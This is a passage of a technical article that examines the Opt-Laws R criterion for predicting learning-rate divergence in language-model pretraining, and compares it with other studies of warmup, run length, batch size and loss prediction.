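| Peak above the threshold or η_L by | Warmup fraction, R criterion | Warmup fraction, quadratic model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 9% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 17% |
| 50% | 2.9% | 56% |
| 130% | 7.6% | 100% |

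The gap would be expected if the curvature of real networks adapts to the learning rate, because the quadratic model keeps curvature fixed.

### What a longer run does to the limit

Run length enters the rule twice. A longer run raises η_L, but if the number of warmup steps stays the same, it also lowers the warmup fraction. The two effects pull in opposite directions. For the model with 0.58 billion weights and a 512-step warmup:

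| Run length (tokens) | Warmup fraction | η_L | Highest safe peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 21% | 0.0028 | 0.0133 |
| 30 billion | 7.2% | 0.0046 | 0.0102 |
| 100 billion | 2.1% | 0.0078 | 0.0106 |
| 300 billion | 0.7% | 0.0126 | 0.0141 |

With a fixed warmup, lengthening the run lowers the limit until the warmup is about 4.5% of the run, then raises it. Extending a short trial run with the same warmup may therefore require a lower peak learning rate, even though η_L has gone up. If the warmup grows in proportion to the run, each doubling in length raises the limit by 35%.

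Most production runs have a warmup well below 4.5%, so the rule does little more for them than compare the peak learning rate with η_L. K2-Horizon's 6.9-billion-weight model had 3,000 warmup steps out of 1.1 million, which raises the limit only 5% above η_L. The rule then implies that a longer run is always safer at a given peak, which conflicts with the late failures that Chen and colleagues found in longer runs.

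### A run outside the grid

Xie and colleagues also trained a model with 4.05 billion weights on 300 billion tokens, with a peak of 0.006 and 2,000 warmup steps. It was about twice as large as the biggest model in the grid, and the run was ten times as long as the longest one there. The rule gives:

- η_L = 0.000795 × 300^0.436 / √4.05 = 0.00475
- warmup fraction = 2,000 / 71,526 = 2.8%
- highest safe peak = 0.00475 × (1 + 17.1 × 0.028) = 0.0070

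The peak learning rate was 26% above η_L but below the limit of 0.0070, so the rule predicts successful training, which is what happened. With 500 warmup steps, the limit would be 0.0053, and the rule would predict divergence at the same peak.

This run tests both of the rule's less obvious features, that the peak can safely exceed η_L and that η_L depends on run length as well as model size. A rule missing either feature would have rejected the run. If η_L were fixed at 0.0017, its value for 30 billion tokens, the highest safe peak would be about 0.0026. To accept a peak of 0.006, η_L has to grow with run length at least as fast as D^0.37, and the fitted exponent is 0.436.

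However, one success can't show where the true limit lies, because a much too permissive rule would also have passed this test. For K2-Horizon's 6.9-billion-weight model, trained on about 22 trillion tokens, the formula gives a critical learning rate of 0.024. That looks far too high, since the model needed 43 rollbacks at a peak of 0.0003.

### The companion formula for the final loss

The other part of Opt-Laws predicts the final loss of runs that do not diverge. Xie and colleagues model training as a stochastic differential equation, which replaces the optimizer's separate steps with continuous, noisy motion. They prove two kinds of bound on that motion, and each provides part of the formula.

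The first bound concerns how quickly the optimizer approaches a minimum. The average squared gradient is at most roughly proportional to N divided by the integral of the learning rate over the run, so a larger integral allows more progress. For the linear schedule, the integral is a·η_max/2 over the warmup plus (S − a)·η_max/2 over the decay.

The second bound concerns the chance of staying trapped near a poor minimum. It grows with the integral of the squared slope of the schedule, which measures how abruptly the learning rate changes. The warmup has a slope of η_max/a for a steps, so its integral is η_max²/a, which halves when the warmup doubles. The bound also divides the integral by the fourth power of the peak learning rate. Xie and colleagues leave out this division in their formula for pretraining but include it when they predict the loss of a model that continues training on new data.

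The formula combines these integrals with N, S and η_max into 15 terms, each raised to a chosen power:

ln(loss) = c₁·F₁ + c₂·F₂ + … + c₁₅·F₁₅ + c₀

Most of the F terms are either one of the integrals or a product or ratio of them. A typical term is the squared-slope integral of the decay divided by the area under the warmup, raised to the power 0.2. Xie and colleagues choose most of the powers by searching a short list of candidates, then fit the coefficients by linear regression on the successful runs. Many of the terms rise and fall together, so the sign of a single coefficient is weak evidence of its term's effect.

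The published coefficients give these predictions for the four runs with 0.58 billion weights and 10 billion tokens:

| Warmup steps | Peak | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.006 | 2.655 | 2.64 |
| 512 | 0.006 | 2.663 | 2.66 |
| 512 | 0.009 | 2.653 | 2.64 |
| 256 | 0.009 | 2.642 | diverged |

The predicted losses for the three successful runs are within about 0.6% of the actual losses. But the formula predicts the lowest loss for the run that diverged, so an engineer who used it alone would have picked the only setting of the four that fails. Xie and colleagues therefore apply the R criterion first and set the predicted loss to 7 wherever R is above 1.

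The theory behind the loss formula treats training as continuous in time, so it could not have produced the R criterion. In the one-weight example with a curvature of 100, a learning rate of 0.021 made the error grow by a tenth at each step. In continuous time, the same rate and curvature shrink the error to 0.12 (e^(−2.1)) of its original size over the same interval. Continuous motion slows down as it approaches the minimum and cannot jump past it, whatever the learning rate. A high learning rate adds noise, which weakens the bound on the gradient, but only gradually, with no critical value at which training fails.

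The theorems therefore do not determine η_L, the comparison of areas or the constant 292. These three come from the hypothesis about time above a critical rate and from the fit to small runs, so the case for using the rule on a new model depends on how well it predicts runs not used in the fit.

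## How well the rule predicts, compared with other methods

Xie and colleagues fitted the R criterion to part of their grid of small runs and tested how well it predicted the rest. The grid has 260 runs of mixture-of-experts models, and 26 of the runs diverged.

The last column of this table gives the shortest warmup for which the published formula predicts success at the highest peak learning rate in the grid, 0.015.

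| Weights | Run length (tokens) | Runs | Diverged | Shortest safe warmup at 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.023 billion | 10 billion | 35 | 0 | 7 steps |
| 0.023 billion | 30 billion | 40 | 0 | none needed |
| 0.17 billion | 10 billion | 35 | 2 | 260 steps |
| 0.17 billion | 30 billion | 40 | 2 | 320 steps |
| 0.58 billion | 10 billion | 35 | 6 | 600 steps |
| 0.58 billion | 30 billion | 40 | 7 | 950 steps |
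| 1.90 billion | 20 billion | 35 | 9 | 1,690 steps |

Divergence became more common with model size: 0 of 75 runs diverged for the smallest model, 4 of 75 for the next, 13 of 75 for the third and 9 of 35 for the largest. The warmup the formula requires also rises with model size. Every warmup in the grid lasted at least 128 steps, so the rule predicts success for all 75 of the smallest model's runs. Almost any other rule would too, so those runs don't really test it.

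### What an F1 score of 0.92 means

Accuracy would be misleading here, because always predicting success would be right 90% of the time and never catch a failure. Xie and colleagues therefore report precision, the share of predicted failures that occurred, and recall, the share of failures that the rule predicted. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

They compared the R criterion with a single cutoff on the peak learning rate and with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability. The inputs were the peak rate, warmup, model size and run length. The number of runs behind each score follows from the published figures:

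| Method | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict success | 0 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cutoff on the peak rate | 15 | 11 | 37 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Logistic regression | 11 | 15 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| R criterion | 23 | 3 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The cutoff on peak learning rate made 48 mistakes, more than always predicting success would have made. It cannot work well on this grid because runs with the same peak can succeed or fail depending on the warmup and the model size. Xie and colleagues attribute the R criterion's three misses to borderline settings in which a long warmup nearly made up for a high peak.

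The R criterion predicted success for 236 runs, of which 3 (1.3%) diverged, compared with 10% of all runs in the grid. The divergence rate among predicted successes may be higher for large models. If all three diverged runs came from the model with 1.9 billion weights, about one in ten of its predicted successes failed.

The recall is also uncertain because there were only 26 failures. The rule caught 23 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 98%. The low end is still above the recall of either alternative. However, this calculation assumes the runs are independent, and many differ only by one increment of peak rate or warmup, so the real uncertainty is larger.

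### Filling gaps in a grid

The scores come from five-fold cross-validation, which works like this:

1. For each combination of model size and run length, randomly divide the settings into five parts.
2. Fit the rule's constants to four of the parts, pooling all sizes and run lengths.
3. Predict the outcomes of the fifth part.
4. Repeat until each part has served once as the test.

Every run in the test had similar runs in the fitting data. For the model with 0.58 billion weights and 10 billion tokens, about 28 of the 35 runs were used to fit the constants that predicted the other 7. The test shows that the formula can fill gaps in a grid, but engineers need to predict the outcome for a model larger than any in the data, which is harder.

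Xie and colleagues could have run a more relevant test on the same 260 runs by fitting the rule to the three smaller models and predicting the 35 runs of the largest. The result would show whether the square-root dependence on model size holds one size beyond those used for fitting. However, only 17 failures, from two model sizes, would be left to determine the rule's four adjustable numbers.

The comparison with logistic regression was also less informative than the scores suggest. Logistic regression had a slight advantage in data, since Xie and colleagues fitted it to 259 runs at a time and predicted the remaining one. But they gave it the raw values of its inputs, and the boundary between success and failure is curved in those values. Once the warmup fraction is well above 6%, the R criterion's highest safe peak is roughly

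17.1 · η_L · (warmup fraction)

which is proportional to the warmup steps, divided by the square root of the model size and by a power of the run length. Taking logarithms turns such a product into a sum, which is exactly what logistic regression can represent. A version that used the logarithms of the same four inputs might have come much closer to 0.92. Part of the gap may therefore come from the choice of units and not from the idea of comparing areas above and below a critical rate.

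### The ten larger runs

Xie and colleagues also trained ten runs beyond the grid, with 1.9 or 4.05 billion weights and 100 or 300 billion tokens. These runs are a demanding test of their other formula, which predicts the final loss. Its average error was 0.2%, compared with 7.6% for a simpler version of Opt-Laws and 10.3% for a competing formula that also accounts for the schedule.

The ten runs barely test the divergence rule. All of them trained successfully, so they could have revealed a false alarm but not a missed failure. Nine of them also had a peak below η_L, where R is zero and the rule predicts success even without warmup. For the 4.05-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens, for example, η_L is 0.0029, and none of the seven peaks was above 0.0012. The only run above η_L had a peak of 0.006 and 2,000 warmup steps. A rule that allowed any peak below 0.0065 would also have been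 right for all ten runs.

Xie and colleagues' experiments with other decay shapes don't fill this gap, since all 15 of those runs also trained without diverging. They show that the loss formula's accuracy varies more than the ten large runs suggest. The prediction was off by 1.5% for the 0.58-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, even though that model was in the grid and the schedule was linear, like those used for fitting.

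Among the settings in the grid that the loss formula had not seen for a given model size and run length, its first choice was the best or second-best in 94% of cases. A constant guess for each model size and run length did this in 3% of cases, although it explained 99.1% of the variation in loss across the grid. Nearly all of that variation comes from model size and run length, so a formula can explain most of it without helping anyone choose a learning rate.

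### Which batch size?

Xie and colleagues give two different batch sizes. They say each step used 1,024 sequences of 1,024 tokens when they describe an early fit to a single model. Their table of settings for all models lists 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, which is four times as much text per step.

The difference in batch size matters because it changes the warmup fraction. A run of 10 billion tokens takes 9,537 steps with the smaller batch and 2,384 with the larger one, so a 256-step warmup is either 2.7% or 10.7% of the run. The longest warmup in the grid, 6,000 steps, would be longer than the whole run with the larger batch. One possible explanation is that only the longer runs used the longest warmups, since the 30-billion-token runs have 40 settings per model and the shorter runs have 35.

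The published constants fit the larger batch better. Xie and colleagues describe three successful runs of the 0.58-billion-weight model on 10 billion tokens. With the larger batch, the R values for these runs are 0.09, 0.35 and 0.36. With the smaller batch, the same warmup steps would cover a quarter of the text and R would be 16 times higher, at about 1.5, 5.6 and 5.8, so the rule would predict failure for all three.

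The main grid seems to use only one batch size. At a fixed batch size and run length, a warmup's number of steps, amount of text and share of the run all rise together, so the grid also can't show which of them protects a run from divergence. The R criterion uses the share, which is risky for an engineer with a much smaller batch, because Topollai and Choromanska found that smaller batches need longer warmups.

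### Do longer runs tolerate higher peaks?

Oddly, the rule's critical rate η_L rises with run length, which Xie and colleagues attribute to longer runs having more time to recover.

That is plausible because they label a run by its final loss alone, and a longer run has more time to come down from an early plateau. But η_L would then partly measure how much damage a run can recover from, rather than how high a learning rate it can tolerate without damage. The loss curves of the successful runs near the boundary would show whether those runs had recovered from an early plateau.

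Other evidence suggests that the failures caused by a short warmup happen early, before run length could matter. Zhou and colleagues saw loss spikes and plateaus only at the very beginning of training. Topollai and Choromanska found that the shortest warmup that prevented failure grew with the peak rate but was often far shorter than the one that gave the lowest loss, which would make sense if warmup prevents failure mainly by getting a run through its first steps. If those steps decide the outcome, two runs with the same peak rate and number of warmup steps should usually both fail or both succeed, whatever their length.

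The grid fits this simpler picture about as well. Across the two middle models, 8 of 70 runs diverged at 10 billion tokens and 9 of 80 at 30 billion, or 11% in both cases. The settings differed slightly between the two lengths, so the match is only approximate.

The R criterion gives a similar result, because the higher η_L of a longer run and its smaller warmup fraction nearly cancel. For the 0.58-billion-weight model with a 256-step warmup, the highest safe peak learning rate falls from 0.0081 at 10 billion tokens to 0.0074 at 30 billion. A rule that used the number of warmup steps but not run length would give almost the same predictions.

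The 300-billion-token run with a peak of 0.006 doesn't settle the matter either. The formula seems to need a critical rate that grows with run length to class this run as safe, but only if warmup counts as a share of the run. If the formula treated every run as 30 billion tokens long, or 7,153 steps, the critical rate for this model would be 0.0017 and its 2,000 warmup steps would count as 28%. The highest safe peak would then be 0.010, so the formula would still class the run as safe.

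Bjorck and colleagues provide clearer evidence in *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*. They trained models of several sizes on 25 to 800 billion tokens, and two runs diverged. Both used 800 billion tokens and the highest learning rate, one with a 50-million-weight model and the other with a 125-million-weight model. They removed only these two runs from their data, so the same models apparently trained without diverging at the same peak learning rates on up to 400 billion tokens. The longer runs diverged despite longer warmups. Warmup lasted 1% of the run or 1,000 steps, whichever was larger, which is about 15,000 steps at 800 billion tokens.

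The R criterion would have predicted success for both. The highest rate was probably four times the one OpenAI had used for GPT-3 models of the same size, or 0.0032 for the smaller model and 0.0024 for the larger:

| Model | Probable peak | η_L at 10 billion tokens | η_L at 800 billion tokens | Result at 800 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million weights | 0.0032 | 0.0097 | 0.066 | diverged |
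| 125 million weights | 0.0024 | 0.0061 | 0.041 | diverged |

The peak learning rates were 17 to 20 times lower than the critical rates. Dropping the run-length term would not have corrected the prediction, because the critical rates for 10 billion tokens are also above the peaks. Differences in setup may explain the size of the error, since Bjorck and colleagues used an eighth as much text per step, cosine decay and models that were not mixtures of experts. But these two runs are still evidence against the direction of the run-length effect, and they resemble the late failures that Chen and colleagues produced in their longer runs. Attention logits are an unlikely cause because both models had QK-norm.

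The rule probably describes failures in which the peak learning rate is too high for a short warmup. Longer runs are more exposed to damage that builds up over hundreds of billions of tokens, which is the opposite of what the recovery argument implies.

### Fitted limits and measured ones

When the peak learning rate is slightly above the threshold, Topollai and Choromanska's quadratic model requires a warmup about 34 times as long as the R criterion does. If the peak exceeds the threshold by a small fraction x, the warmup must take up about a fraction 2x of the run under the quadratic model and x/17.1 under the R criterion.

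This gap does not show that either formula is wrong, because the two thresholds are different quantities. The quadratic model uses the curvature limit as its threshold, while η_L was chosen to make the R criterion fit the grid. Nobody measured the curvature of Xie and colleagues' models. If the models' curvature limit was higher than η_L, the two formulas could agree on the outcome of a given run.

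The R criterion and the quadratic model can agree on all four runs that Xie and colleagues describe in detail, of which only the one with a peak learning rate of 0.009 and 256 warmup steps failed. The R criterion gives the correct outcomes with η_L at 0.0028, and the quadratic model does so if the curvature limit is between about 0.0079 and 0.0085. This range is narrow, and it is only rough because the quadratic model keeps the learning rate at its peak after warmup, whereas in these runs it began to decay at once. Four outcomes therefore can't distinguish a lenient formula with a low threshold from a strict one with a high threshold, but a direct measurement of the sharpness could.

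*Directional Curvature from Armijo Backtracking* (2026) more directly, though roughly, estimates how large a step the local curvature allows. It uses an Armijo line search, which starts with a large trial step along the optimizer's direction and shrinks it until the loss falls by a sufficient amount. For an image classifier trained with Adam, the accepted step averaged 0.04 over a 200-step warmup, and training diverged at a learning rate close to that scale. With a safety factor of 0.25, Adam remained stable in all the paper's experiments, which included a model the size of GPT-2.

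Unlike the R criterion, this method doesn't need a grid of failed runs for each new architecture, because it probes the model the engineer is about to train. But the engineer has to start training to use it. The search for the divergence boundary used runs of only 400 steps, so it could not detect failures that develop later.

### What other forecasts leave out

Most methods for choosing settings before a long run predict either the best learning rate or the final loss. The two most relevant are the sweeps across run lengths by Bjorck and colleagues and a language model that Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, trained to predict the result of a run from its full list of settings. Here is how they compare with the rule and the line search:

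| Method | Output | Work needed for a new model | Treatment of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| R criterion (Xie and colleagues) | Success or divergence | A hand calculation, or a new grid of runs if the design changes | Fits its constants to them |
| Sweeps across run lengths (Bjorck and colleagues) | Best peak learning rate | A sweep of short runs | Removes them |
| Language model (Zhang and colleagues) | Final loss or whole loss curve | One prediction per setting, or new training logs if the design changes | Removes them |
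| Line search (*Directional Curvature from Armijo Backtracking*) | Highest safe rate for one model | About 200 training steps | Chooses a safety factor that avoids them |

Refitting the R criterion takes a lot of compute relative to a small project, but little relative to a large one. If compute is estimated roughly as active weights times tokens, the 260 runs used 2.4 times as much as one 300-billion-token run of the 4.05-billion-weight model, but less than 1% of what it takes to train a 7-billion-weight model on 22 trillion tokens.

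### The best learning rate for a longer run

Bjorck and colleagues did more than 250 training runs with models of 50 million to 7 billion weights. For each model and run length, they tried at least five peak learning rates, usually between a quarter of and four times the GPT-3 rate. They fitted a parabola to the final loss against the logarithm of the rate and took its lowest point as the best rate.

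The best rate fell steadily as runs got longer. For the 50-million-weight model, it was 0.0015 at 25 billion tokens, 0.0006 at 100 billion and 0.0002 at 400 billion. For models with at least 760 million weights, they summarize the trend in one formula:

best peak rate = 0.00155 · N^(−0.23) · D^(−0.32)

N is the number of weights in billions and D is the run length in billions of tokens. An engineer who finds that a learning rate of 0.0005 works best in a 30-billion-token trial can estimate the best rate for 300 billion tokens by multiplying by 10^(−0.32), or 0.48, which gives 0.00024.

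Bjorck and colleagues tested this kind of forecast by fitting the trend to runs of up to 100 billion tokens and predicting the best learning rate for runs of up to 800 billion. For the 50-million-weight model, the predictions were within about 10–15%, whereas keeping the best rate from 100 billion tokens would have been off by more than 250% at 800 billion. The Opt-Laws divergence rule has not been tested on a comparable extrapolation that included failed runs.

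The best rate and the highest safe rate can move in different directions, but the two formulas together give a strange picture. These are their values for a model with 1 billion weights:

| Run length (tokens) | Best peak rate | η_L | η_L divided by best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 0.00052 | 0.0035 | 7 |
| 100 billion | 0.00035 | 0.0059 | 17 |
| 300 billion | 0.00025 | 0.0096 | 38 |
| 1 trillion | 0.00017 | 0.016 | 95 |

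Together, the two formulas predict an enormous safety margin for a trillion-token run at the best rate, but the experience of teams with long runs suggests that divergence is still a concern. The last two rows go beyond the data behind both formulas for a model of this size, but the gap already widens within the range that Bjorck and colleagues tested.

Batch size may explain some of the conflict. Filatov, Ebert and colleagues (*Time Transfer*, 2024) trained models with 32 million to 354 million weights on up to 275 billion tokens at many batch sizes. With batches of 262,000 or 1 million tokens, the best learning rate fell by a factor of four as the run became 128 times longer. With batches of 17 million or 67 million tokens, it rose by up to a factor of four.

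They explain this through the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches bring little benefit. It grew roughly in proportion to the run length. In their fitted formula, the best learning rate for a given run length is highest when the batch equals the critical size, and it drops on either side. As the run gets longer, a small batch falls further below the critical size and needs a lower rate, while a very large batch gets closer to it and can use a higher one.

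Bjorck and colleagues used 0.5 million tokens per step, a batch size at which Filatov and colleagues would expect the best learning rate to fall as runs get longer. Xie and colleagues used 4.2 million, which is between the batch sizes where the best rate fell and those where it rose. The highest safe rate may depend on batch size in a similar way, though neither study measured that. If it does, a run-length effect fitted at one batch size could have the wrong sign at another.

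These trends also depend on the warmup. Topollai and Choromanska point out that studies of run length used different warmup rules, which can change which learning rate looks best. Filatov and colleagues kept the warmup at 524,288 tokens in their main runs, which is two steps with a batch of 262,000 tokens but less than one step with a batch of 17 million. Too little warmup may explain why the best learning rate was lower in some of their short, large-batch runs.

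Work on a theoretical basis for these trends is recent. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* notes that transferring settings across batch sizes and run lengths often still relies on empirical rules. It instead derives the best settings by minimizing theoretical bounds on how quickly an optimizer converges, so it also recommends settings rather than predicting the limit beyond which training fails.

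### A language model that predicts the loss

Zhang and colleagues built their predictor from the logs of 5,130 runs from two open projects, without doing any training runs of their own. About half the logs came from Marin's comparison of optimizers, and the rest from *Predictable Scale* (2025), a study that fits formulas for the best learning rate and batch size. Such data takes a lot of computing to produce. *Predictable Scale* involved training more than 3,700 models on 100 trillion tokens, which took almost a million hours on Nvidia H800 chips.

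The predictor works as follows:

1. A standard formula estimates the best achievable loss from model size and run length alone.
2. The run's settings, such as the optimizer, number of layers, peak rate, warmup and batch size, go into Qwen3-1.7B, an open language model with 1.7 billion weights.
3. The language model, which Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on past runs, predicts how far the actual loss will be from the formula's estimate.
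4. Adding the two numbers gives the predicted final loss.

The language-model method was trained on 3,225 runs of models with up to 430 million weights and tested on all 1,109 runs of larger models, up to 1.2 billion weights. The R criterion lacks a test of this kind. On the larger models, the method's average error was 0.017 nats for Marin's runs and 0.022 for the others, compared with 0.024 and 0.044 for the standard formula alone. A language model was not essential for errors this small. On the *Predictable Scale* runs, where only a few settings varied, an ordinary method based on decision trees had an average error of 0.025 nats.

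The predictor was less reliable at choosing settings far outside its training data, where it tended to recommend learning rates that were too high, the more dangerous error for someone trying to avoid divergence. For a model with 1.07 billion weights and 2 billion tokens, its recommended learning rate and batch size gave a loss 2.4% above the best, while the formula from *Predictable Scale* came within 0.3%. The gap shrank to 0.1% at 57 billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the predictor is biased towards the higher rates that suited the small models in its training data.

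It also can't give a warning, because Zhang and colleagues removed the failed runs before training. They excluded unfinished runs and any run that met one of these conditions:

- The final loss was above 4.
- The final loss was more than 0.3 nats above the best run with the same model size and run length.
- The loss rose too steeply, on average, over any 5% stretch of training.

This definition is far stricter than Xie and colleagues' threshold of 6. A run that ended 0.4 nats above the best would count as a failure only under the stricter definition, so merging the two collections would require relabeling the runs. The collections don't overlap in design either, since Zhang and colleagues' data included no mixture-of-experts models.

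Removing failed runs makes sense for predicting the loss of successful ones, because a few losses near 7 would distort the fit. But a predictor fitted only to successful runs tends to continue the trend smoothly past the point where training breaks down. Xie and colleagues' loss formula has the same weakness, which is why they apply the R criterion first.

Zhang and colleagues' predictor has no such check, but the discarded logs could provide one. The same language model could learn from these logs to estimate the chance that a run will fail, using settings that the R criterion ignores, such as the optimizer, batch size and weight decay. The third condition in their filter would be especially useful because it picks out runs that became unstable partway through, even if they ended with an ordinary loss.
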